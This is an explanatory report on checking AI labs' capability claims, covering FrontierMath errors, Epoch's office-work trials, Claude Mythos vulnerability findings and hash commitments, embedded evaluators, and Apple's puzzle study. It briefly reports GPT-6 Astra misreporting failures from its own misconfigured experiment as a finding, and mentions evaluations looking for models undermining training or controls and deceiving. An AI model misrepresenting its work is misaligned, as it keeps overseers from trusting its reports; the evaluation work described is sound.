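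Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point difference between the two scores. OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch used 290, and with sets of that size, chance would typically move the difference by about 4 points. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing power, or that its problems might have been easier for the model. OpenAI had said in December that its figure came from a setting with very heavy computation. It had also confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released was a different version from the one it had tested in December.

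Each of these could lower a score without any dishonesty, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed. To separate them, someone would have to run the December model on Epoch's 290 problems with Epoch's harness. OpenAI never released that model, so a test of the released o3 could not give Glazer the confirmation he had wanted. The 10% score is the better guide to what customers received, but it doesn't show that the 25% was false.

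Epoch published the lower score even though it had a financial reason to avoid embarrassing its sponsor, OpenAI, which had also commissioned it to produce even harder problems.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

For more than a year, the argument over FrontierMath was about who could see the answers. In May 2026, many of the answers turned out to be wrong. An AI-assisted review by Epoch had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers went through them, Epoch released a second version of the benchmark on June 12.

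| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the revision | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems now | 295 | 43 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% |

An error in a benchmark usually hurts the models that solve the problem correctly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists an example among its earlier fixes. Epoch had misprinted one of the public problems, and several models answered 281718171540, which was correct for the question as printed. If every flaw in the old Tier 4 penalized correct answers in this way, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%.

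The corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of the models broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Past comparisons between models therefore look more trustworthy than the percentages from the uncorrected version, including both of o3's.

Secrecy probably helped the errors persist, because only Epoch, OpenAI, and the mathematicians who had written and vetted the questions and answers could compare them. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems and a strong interest in correct scoring, yet hundreds of scores came out before the revision.

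Using AI in the review could bias the corrections in models' favor. If reviewers look hardest at problems where models disagree with the official answer, they will find errors that lower models' scores and miss errors that raise them. The human review reduces that risk, but outsiders can check it only on the 12 public problems.

### Who can see which problems now

Tier 4 came out of the later commission, and Epoch kept more of it from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an account of tests on the first version, gives the division of the 48 private problems. With the arrangement for the lower tiers, it looked like this:

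| Problems | What OpenAI received | What other labs received |
|---|---|---|
| Most of Tiers 1–3 | Statements and solutions | Nothing |
| 50 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 | Statements | Nothing |
| 28 problems in Tier 4 | Statements and solutions | Nothing |
| 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 | Nothing | Nothing |

As with ARC-AGI, testing a company's model could also leak questions through the company's servers, though the LessWrong post called this quite unlikely. Since the June revision, Epoch AI has described OpenAI's exclusive access only as covering "a subset" of the benchmark.

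The held-out part of Tier 4 allowed a direct test for contamination. In two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems, five of them among the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. If the model had learned from the solutions OpenAI held, most of the eight should have been among the 28 that OpenAI could see. Eight problems are too few to prove that there was no contamination, but the result is some evidence against it.

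The same runs also show how unstable results on a small test can be. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each run, for a score of 13%, but they were not the same six problems.

### 97.6%

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported these scores on the revised Tier 4. The last column converts the scores to numbers of problems, since 41 of the 43 problems are private.

| Model | Score | Problems solved out of 41 |
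|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is therefore four problems. OpenAI says it reports the best score a model achieved at any level of reasoning effort, and picking the best of several runs raises a score slightly.

OpenAI's access can't explain much of Astra's score. Even if all seven problems that Epoch removed had come from the held-out 20, and the division otherwise stayed the same, 13 held-out problems would remain. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it must have solved at least 12 of those 13. Anthropic has no access to the problems or solutions, and its best models still solved 36 of the 41, so a model evidently doesn't need to have seen the answers to do very well on this test.

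The corrections also don't account for much of the improvement since GPT-5 Pro's 13%. Even if all 19 flawed problems were among the 48 private ones and had been impossible to get right, GPT-5 Pro would have solved six of the remaining 29, or 21%. Astra's result is a real and very large advance in solving hard mathematics problems with definite answers.

It also leaves Tier 4 with almost nothing to measure, since a better model could gain only one more point. Epoch's harder test is a separate collection called *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which systems-analysis.ru describes as a set of unsolved research questions. No lab can obtain the answers in advance because nobody has them, which removes the problem with the original benchmark. Specialist mathematicians and purpose-built programs judge the solutions, so Epoch again needs experts for some of the grading.

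### The same model at Epoch's office

Astra stands out most in mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* combines results from many tests into an index for each subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

Epoch has also tried a test with no answer key. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave the best AI agents three tasks that people at Epoch had done, most of them close to his own work. They failed all three, though Ho expected AI agents to succeed by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that such subjective trials are underused, because ordinary benchmarks all share the same bottlenecks.

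That October, Epoch ran a larger version with six models and 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch scored the work by the criteria it would use for an employee's. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

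GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have earned their points on the easier parts of each task. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it.

Astra failed at a small pilot experiment that Epoch asked it to run on other AI models. It set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. On another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

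In November, Epoch tested six models again, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard for an employee on any task. The two models roughly tied at the top of Epoch's overall index of benchmark results, where Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. At Epoch's own work they were far apart:

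| Model | Average score on Epoch's tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | About 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% |

A buyer who used the index to choose between them would have missed a 17-point difference. The models had strengths too, and two of Anthropic's analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. But on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

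### What an answer key can't measure

The FrontierMath score could be accurate despite the gap between 97.6% and 65%. By the time a model sees a FrontierMath problem, a mathematician has already done large parts of a researcher's job by deciding that the question is worth asking, stating it precisely and making sure it has one answer. FrontierMath also leaves out the stage where Astra's pilot experiment went wrong, when someone has to notice that a surprising result comes from a mistake in the setup.

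An all-or-nothing score also doesn't measure how much fixing an answer needs. This hardly matters when the answer is a number, because a wrong number is useless. But a report that is two-thirds right may save an employee time, or it may take longer to fix than to write from scratch, and neither kind of score distinguishes these cases. Hong and colleagues think the need for fixing may help explain why AI's effect on the economy has grown more slowly than its benchmark scores. They also point out that test makers favor tasks that are easy to grade, and that labs sometimes train their models for particular tests.

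Epoch's study has limits that its headline doesn't convey. Eleven tasks from one research group are a narrow sample of office work, and with a single attempt at each, luck could have a large effect on the results. The choice of tasks also makes failure more likely. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops the tasks that models have mastered, models will keep failing most of the remaining tasks even as they take over more of the work. The finding that no model met the standard on any task is informative about those tasks, but it understates what the models can do at Epoch.

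Grading by hand is slower than comparing numbers and gives the graders more discretion. Using AI models as graders would save time, but Hong found that the models rated their own work above better work by people.

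## Models the public cannot use

Epoch could give its own work to Astra and Fable because their makers sell access to them. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. Anthropic (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws.

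Attackers could use that skill too, so Anthropic first offered the model to organizations that maintain important software, in a program called Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. Everyone else had to judge the claim from the flaws the model had found and reports from people with access.

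### Flaws that anyone can inspect once they are fixed

Anthropic published its methods on the day of the announcement. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that the team put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. Each copy of the model focused on a different file. Another copy then reviewed the reports and discarded trivial ones. The team focused on memory errors partly because a standard diagnostic tool can confirm them, which makes false alarms easy to catch.

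Searching for unknown flaws also avoids contamination, since a model's training data can't describe a flaw that nobody has written about. When the team gave Mythos some known flaws in Linux, it sometimes cited published explanations of them.

The oldest flaw the team described was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an outsider crash a machine over the network. OpenBSD's developers have fixed it, so anyone who can read the code can compare the old and new versions and confirm that the flaw was real. Carlini and colleagues reported that the search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but they noted that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

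In April, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so the claim of "thousands" was mostly an extrapolation. Security contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, if this held for the rest, Mythos had found more than a thousand further critical flaws. But Anthropic was paying the contractors, and the reports they reviewed may not have been typical because it sent them the flaws it considered most severe.

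More evidence has appeared since then. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which showed these totals on November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
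| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but they reviewed only about one in six. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, and it warns that these may include false alarms. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, although patches take time. The 629 patches are strong evidence because the maintainers, who don't work for Anthropic, judged each flaw worth fixing.

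The dashboard doesn't show how many of these flaws only Mythos could have found. It combines the results of all Claude models, including ones that anyone can use, while the April claim was that Mythos was far ahead of them.

### How a hash commitment works

Anthropic couldn't describe the unpatched flaws without helping attackers, but it recognized that leaving out the details made some of its claims hard to verify. So it used a hash commitment, a way to prove later that one had a document without revealing it now.

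A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string. In April Anthropic used a function called SHA-3, in a version that produces 56 characters. The procedure has four steps:

1. Anthropic writes a report about a flaw and computes the report's hash.
2. It publishes the hash and keeps the report secret. For a flaw in software that runs virtual machines, the hash begins with b63304b2.
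3. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the report.
4. Anyone can compute the hash of the published report and compare it with the one from step 2.

If the two match, Anthropic had exactly that report when it published the hash. It could not have substituted a different one, because finding two documents with the same hash would take roughly 2^112 attempts, or about 5 × 10^33. An attacker also cannot work backward from the hash to the report. In practice, they could only guess the whole text and check whether it gives the same hash, which might work for a one-word document but not for a detailed technical report.

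Until Anthropic publishes the report, the hash proves very little. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the files "could be empty." An empty file always has the same hash, beginning with 6b4e0342, and none of the 15 hashes in the April post matches it. But the files could still contain text unrelated to any flaw. Even after publication, a matching hash doesn't show which model found the flaw or how much people helped.

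In its April post, Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of notifying the software's maintainer. The 135 days start only when Anthropic sends the notice, and a shortage of human reviewers has delayed many notices.

A dishonest company could also commit to a hundred guesses and reveal only the correct ones. The defense is to publish a complete list and leave the failures on it. Anthropic's ledger now has 7,349 commitments, and when the company withdraws one, the hash stays in the ledger with a note. The dates are less secure because they come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A skeptic who wants to prove when a commitment became public needs an independently saved copy of the page.

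### Tests by people who had access

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Mythos on exercises the institute had designed. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

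This was better evidence than Anthropic's own tests, because the institute chose the tasks and doesn't sell AI models. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute said it could not tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system.

In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The improvement from three successes to six isn't conclusive, because two versions that each had a 45% chance of success would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The successes on the second simulation, which no model had finished before, are more persuasive.

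Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Anthropic's partners had received the newer version on April 7, and that some of the early results from outside testers came from a weaker internal version. The opposite had happened with OpenAI's o3, when outsiders tested a stronger model than the one customers later got.

The mix-up affected a widely shared objection. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted that the institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that anyone could use GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that the comparison held for the weaker version. Any difference was also hard to see on several of the tests because both models scored near the maximum.

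Epoch AI then combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. The version that partners used was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), compared with about three months for GPT-5.5 (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Many of the scores came from the labs' own reports.

Glasswing partners gave more practical accounts. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year of security testing in under three weeks, though the company was also using OpenAI's models. XBOW, a start-up that tests companies' defenses, called Mythos "extremely powerful for source code audits." But according to Axios' *Tapping the powers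 of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), XBOW found the model weaker at confirming that flaws were exploitable and said it sometimes exaggerated their practical importance.

The partners had some reason to praise the model, since Anthropic was giving them free use of it and their competitors might not have it. Their criticisms are therefore the most credible part of what they said.

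### Attempts to match the findings with public models

Some skeptics suspected that Anthropic was advertising. A company that sells AI models gets a lot of attention by saying its latest is too dangerous to sell, and few people can contradict it. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the 244-page document accompanying the model spent only seven pages on the model's alleged danger. Those pages had no baseline for comparison and never used the standard term for a publicly cataloged flaw.

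The technical post did include comparisons. In a test on known Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Anthropic ran this test itself, without some of the browser's usual protections, but the difference is too large to be luck.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws, gave some of Anthropic's published examples to small or inexpensive models. All eight that he tried detected a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. One of them used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One open-weights model reconstructed the full explanation, while another labeled the code robust.

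Fort had first isolated the code that contained each flaw, and for FreeBSD he had added background about where the data came from. As he said in the article, his experiment therefore measured whether a model could recognize a flaw in a short passage, not whether it could find one in a whole operating system. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, a reply to the skeptics, argued that this help made the experiment a poor match for what Mythos had done.

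A reader found another problem by giving one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code. The model still reported a flaw. Fort then reran the test with six models, testing each three times on both versions of the code. All six found the flaw in the original every time, but only one recognized in all three runs that the repaired version was safe. Three got the repaired version wrong every time.

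False alarms matter in a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain flaws. A model that catches all 10 but also flags half of the safe functions would produce almost 5,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to check them all. Fort concluded that the surrounding system, which filters the model's reports, matters more than the model.

He also objected to critics who judged AISLE by these small experiments. In a comment on the reply, he pointed to the flaws that AISLE's full system had found in heavily tested software and said that it had clearly outperformed Mythos on one target. In his article, he counts more than 180 externally validated flaws in over 30 projects since mid-2025. That record shows that specialists can find serious flaws with models that were already available, but not that those models would do as well as Mythos if given Anthropic's much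 simpler instructions.

Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a closer comparison, which used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with a standard procedure that divided the code into chunks. The company concluded that public models already had the capabilities Anthropic had pointed to. But it tested whether they could reproduce the findings "or at least get meaningful traction" on them, a lower standard than the paper's title suggests. Its staff also knew that each program contained a flaw worth finding.

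Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, may have been the hardest test of Mythos's ability to find flaws, because people and other AI tools had already examined the program closely. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a major advance in turning known flaws into working attacks, but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain. After the launch, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organizations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also greatly increased spending on the search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget.

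This fits the evidence well, and Anthropic had made a similar distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the publicly available Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked but was much worse at exploiting them. The skeptics were right that public models could already find many flaws, but they had not matched the more alarming claim about exploiting them.

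A fair comparison would give Mythos and the best public models the same unexamined code and the same budget. Reviewers would then count the real flaws without knowing which model had reported them. Outsiders would have needed Anthropic's help to run this test, but Anthropic could have arranged it without releasing Mythos.

### Assessors inside the labs

Outside testers of a withheld model usually see only what the model does in the test. An embedded assessor works inside the company and may also see how the company trains the model and decides how to use it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

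Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the first team came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment and workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

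| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Limited to subjects agreed in advance |
| Main subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Model alignment, safeguards and monitoring |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove certain non-public information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

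OpenAI can also ask an assessor to delay publication. A delay can protect the public if the assessor has found a weakness that OpenAI still has to fix, but the model may be outdated by the time readers see the report.

The work at OpenAI is narrower and, for at least two of the assessors, temporary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months there looking for attempts by models to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception. Transluce announced the agreement on November 13, so that work would end in late December at the earliest.

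Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they have less access than Altman had promised. That criticism is fair, because assessors who can examine only agreed subjects may miss problems elsewhere. Apollo Research did secure the right, which it calls "meta-transparency," to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to let it see something important, readers should at least be able to find out.

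Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Under an agreement with Anthropic, the consulting firm Accenture will evaluate models and test their safeguards. According to the announcement, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more reason than a nonprofit to stay on good terms with a leading AI company.

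Social ties and reliance on a lab for access can also threaten an evaluator's independence. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a building with some of them. Gyges thought that an accountant with comparable ties would have to refuse the audit. Gyges also pointed out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The later agreement gave METR more freedom to publish, but unlike a bank, which can't turn its regulator away, Anthropic still grants access voluntarily.

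### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

METR's earlier work at Anthropic was more restricted. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, relied entirely on an internal version of the company's report. Anthropic could have removed any passage or blocked the whole review. It did neither, and METR said the company's feedback had not changed its conclusions.

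On November 5, METR published its first results from the new level of access, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a claim is unusually hard to check from outside. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But most of the METR staff involved judged it likely only that the models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. This finding is somewhat narrower, since much of real research is not well specified.

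The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and internal accounts that nobody could have discovered without seeing both. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In its private report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it sounded much more certain than the private one.

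In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Gyges's criticism is weaker because METR did not simply endorse its host's report.

Readers can see METR's conclusion but can't check most of the reasoning behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern.

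METR reduced the damage by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about them, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. A skeptic would need Anthropic's permission to see this evidence, whereas a skeptic of the Riemann hypothesis proof could run another checker on the same files.

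Access alone doesn't solve this problem. EconoTimes cited Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. If two embedded teams separately ran the same test and got similar results, the public would have more reason to believe both, even if the data stayed secret.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A lab can also publish internal measurements for anyone to analyze. OpenAI did this on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives the pretraining loss of its base models over several years. Mowshowitz called the release "an excellent sign."

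Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the probability rises to 1/2, the loss drops to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2. OpenAI used its own code as the test text.

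In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This was surprising because standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing power used to train it, suggest that progress should slow down. A typical law has this form:

loss = a × C^(−b)

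Here C is the amount of computation, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.05, multiplying the computation by ten lowers the loss by about 11%. Another tenfold increase lowers the remaining loss by the same percentage, which is a smaller absolute reduction. To make progress seven times faster, a lab would need an enormous increase in computation or much better methods.

Outsiders can repeat METR's calculation from the published figures and see how much the factor of seven depends on the starting date, which matters because the recent period is less than a year long. METR's role here differs from its role at Anthropic because anyone who distrusts its analysis can do their own.

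Outsiders have to take the loss figures on trust because the test code and many of the models are private. Private code is less likely than a public web page to cause contamination, but it still can. AI also now writes much of the code at leading labs. If the test included such code, it might be easy for a newer model to predict because similar models wrote it. Comparing losses across several years also requires adjusting for changes in how models divide text into tokens.

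OpenAI could address some of these doubts without publishing its code. It could publish a hash of the test file so an assessor could later confirm the company had used the same file throughout. It could let one of its four embedded assessors rerun the measurements. It could also report the loss on public texts written after it trained the models, so researchers could run open-weights models on the same texts and compare the results.

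Even accurate loss figures are only indirect evidence of what a model can do. A lower loss usually comes with better performance, but users can't infer from it which tasks the model can now complete. OpenAI's post went further, saying that AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The record makes that forecast more plausible, but a trend of less than a year can't establish it.

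### Anthropic's statement about computing power

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also shared internal information in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that better algorithms, not more computation, had accounted for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

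That figure is modest for a leading lab, by a rough calculation. If a company has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and uses them at 40% of their capacity, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches 10^26 in about 29 days.

Outsiders can do this arithmetic, but they have to guess the number of chips, the length of the training run and how efficiently the lab used its hardware. If each guess is twice the true value, the estimate will be eight times too high. Kaplan's correction is therefore believable, but he published only a ceiling for most models, not a figure for each, so outsiders can't tell which estimates were wrong or by how much.

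His claim about algorithms is even harder to test. A skeptic would have to train models with old and new methods, using the same amount of computation, and compare the results. Researchers can do that for published methods, but Anthropic keeps many of its own secret. Kaplan also called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his main point, because researchers need a lot of computation for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, even if the final training run is fairly small.

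His post and OpenAI's loss record both suggest that improved methods are driving recent progress. But the two companies measured different things, and neither released enough information for an outsider to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computation.

### A deadline for outside auditors

The embedded assessors arrived by voluntary agreement, and the US government is now trying to make outside checks routine. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On December 3 the White House said that six of them had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

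The commitments are still voluntary, and "auditor" could mean very different things. A team like METR's at Anthropic can examine much more of a company's work than a team on a six-week project with a fixed subject. OpenAI presented its four pilots as part of fulfilling the accord, so a company may be able to meet its pledge by giving auditors fairly limited access.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first AI auditors may have to start work before they know what standards the companies must meet. Financial auditors, by contrast, check a company's accounts against rules that already exist.

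## When skeptics' own claims are tested

Outsiders can test claims that AI cannot do something with the same methods they use on AI labs' claims. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 failed completely once a puzzle got hard enough. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, soon wrote about the result in *The Guardian* under a headline about "puzzles a child can do." Other critics treated it as proof that the models don't reason at all.

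### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues distrusted the usual mathematics tests because of contamination. People did better on the 2025 AIME contest than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, which suggested that the models had seen the older questions in training. The team therefore chose puzzles that it could make harder by adding pieces.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
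| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Grows roughly in line with n |
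| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order | Grows roughly in line with n |

The main tests compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning. Each model had 25 attempts at every puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program replayed the moves and marked the answer wrong if any move was illegal.

The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning."

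The researchers also gave the models a procedure for solving each puzzle, which didn't help. This is striking for the Tower of Hanoi, because the procedure determines every move. It means less for Checker Jumping, where the procedure was to try every legal move and back up when stuck, so a model following it would still have had to search for the solution.

### How long a Tower of Hanoi answer gets

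To move n disks, a player has to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves. The table uses an estimate of 10 tokens per move from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the first well-known rebuttal.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them once |
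|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model can't write out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks, even if it can solve the puzzle. A model that lists the moves once in its reasoning and again in its answer runs out of tokens at 12 disks. Apple's original charts included puzzles with more than 12 disks, which the revised paper drops.

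But the limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where two full lists take about 5,100 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues also point out that the first illegal move at that size typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before the model could have reached the limit.

Counting only perfect answers as correct explains part of the sudden drop. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect answer is 0.99 raised to the number of moves, which is 73% for 5 disks, 28% for 7, 8% for 8 and 0.003% for 10. A steady error rate of 1% therefore looks like a collapse on a chart of perfect answers. But the models' errors weren't steady. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

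### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

More embarrassingly, some of Apple's boat puzzles had no solution. A boat with k seats can carry n pairs across safely only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1, so three seats are enough for five pairs but not for six. Apple used a three-seat boat for all its larger puzzles, including those with six or more pairs, and marked every answer to the unsolvable ones wrong.

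A simple program would have caught this. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, which makes 2^13, or 8,192, possible positions. A laptop can search all of them almost instantly.

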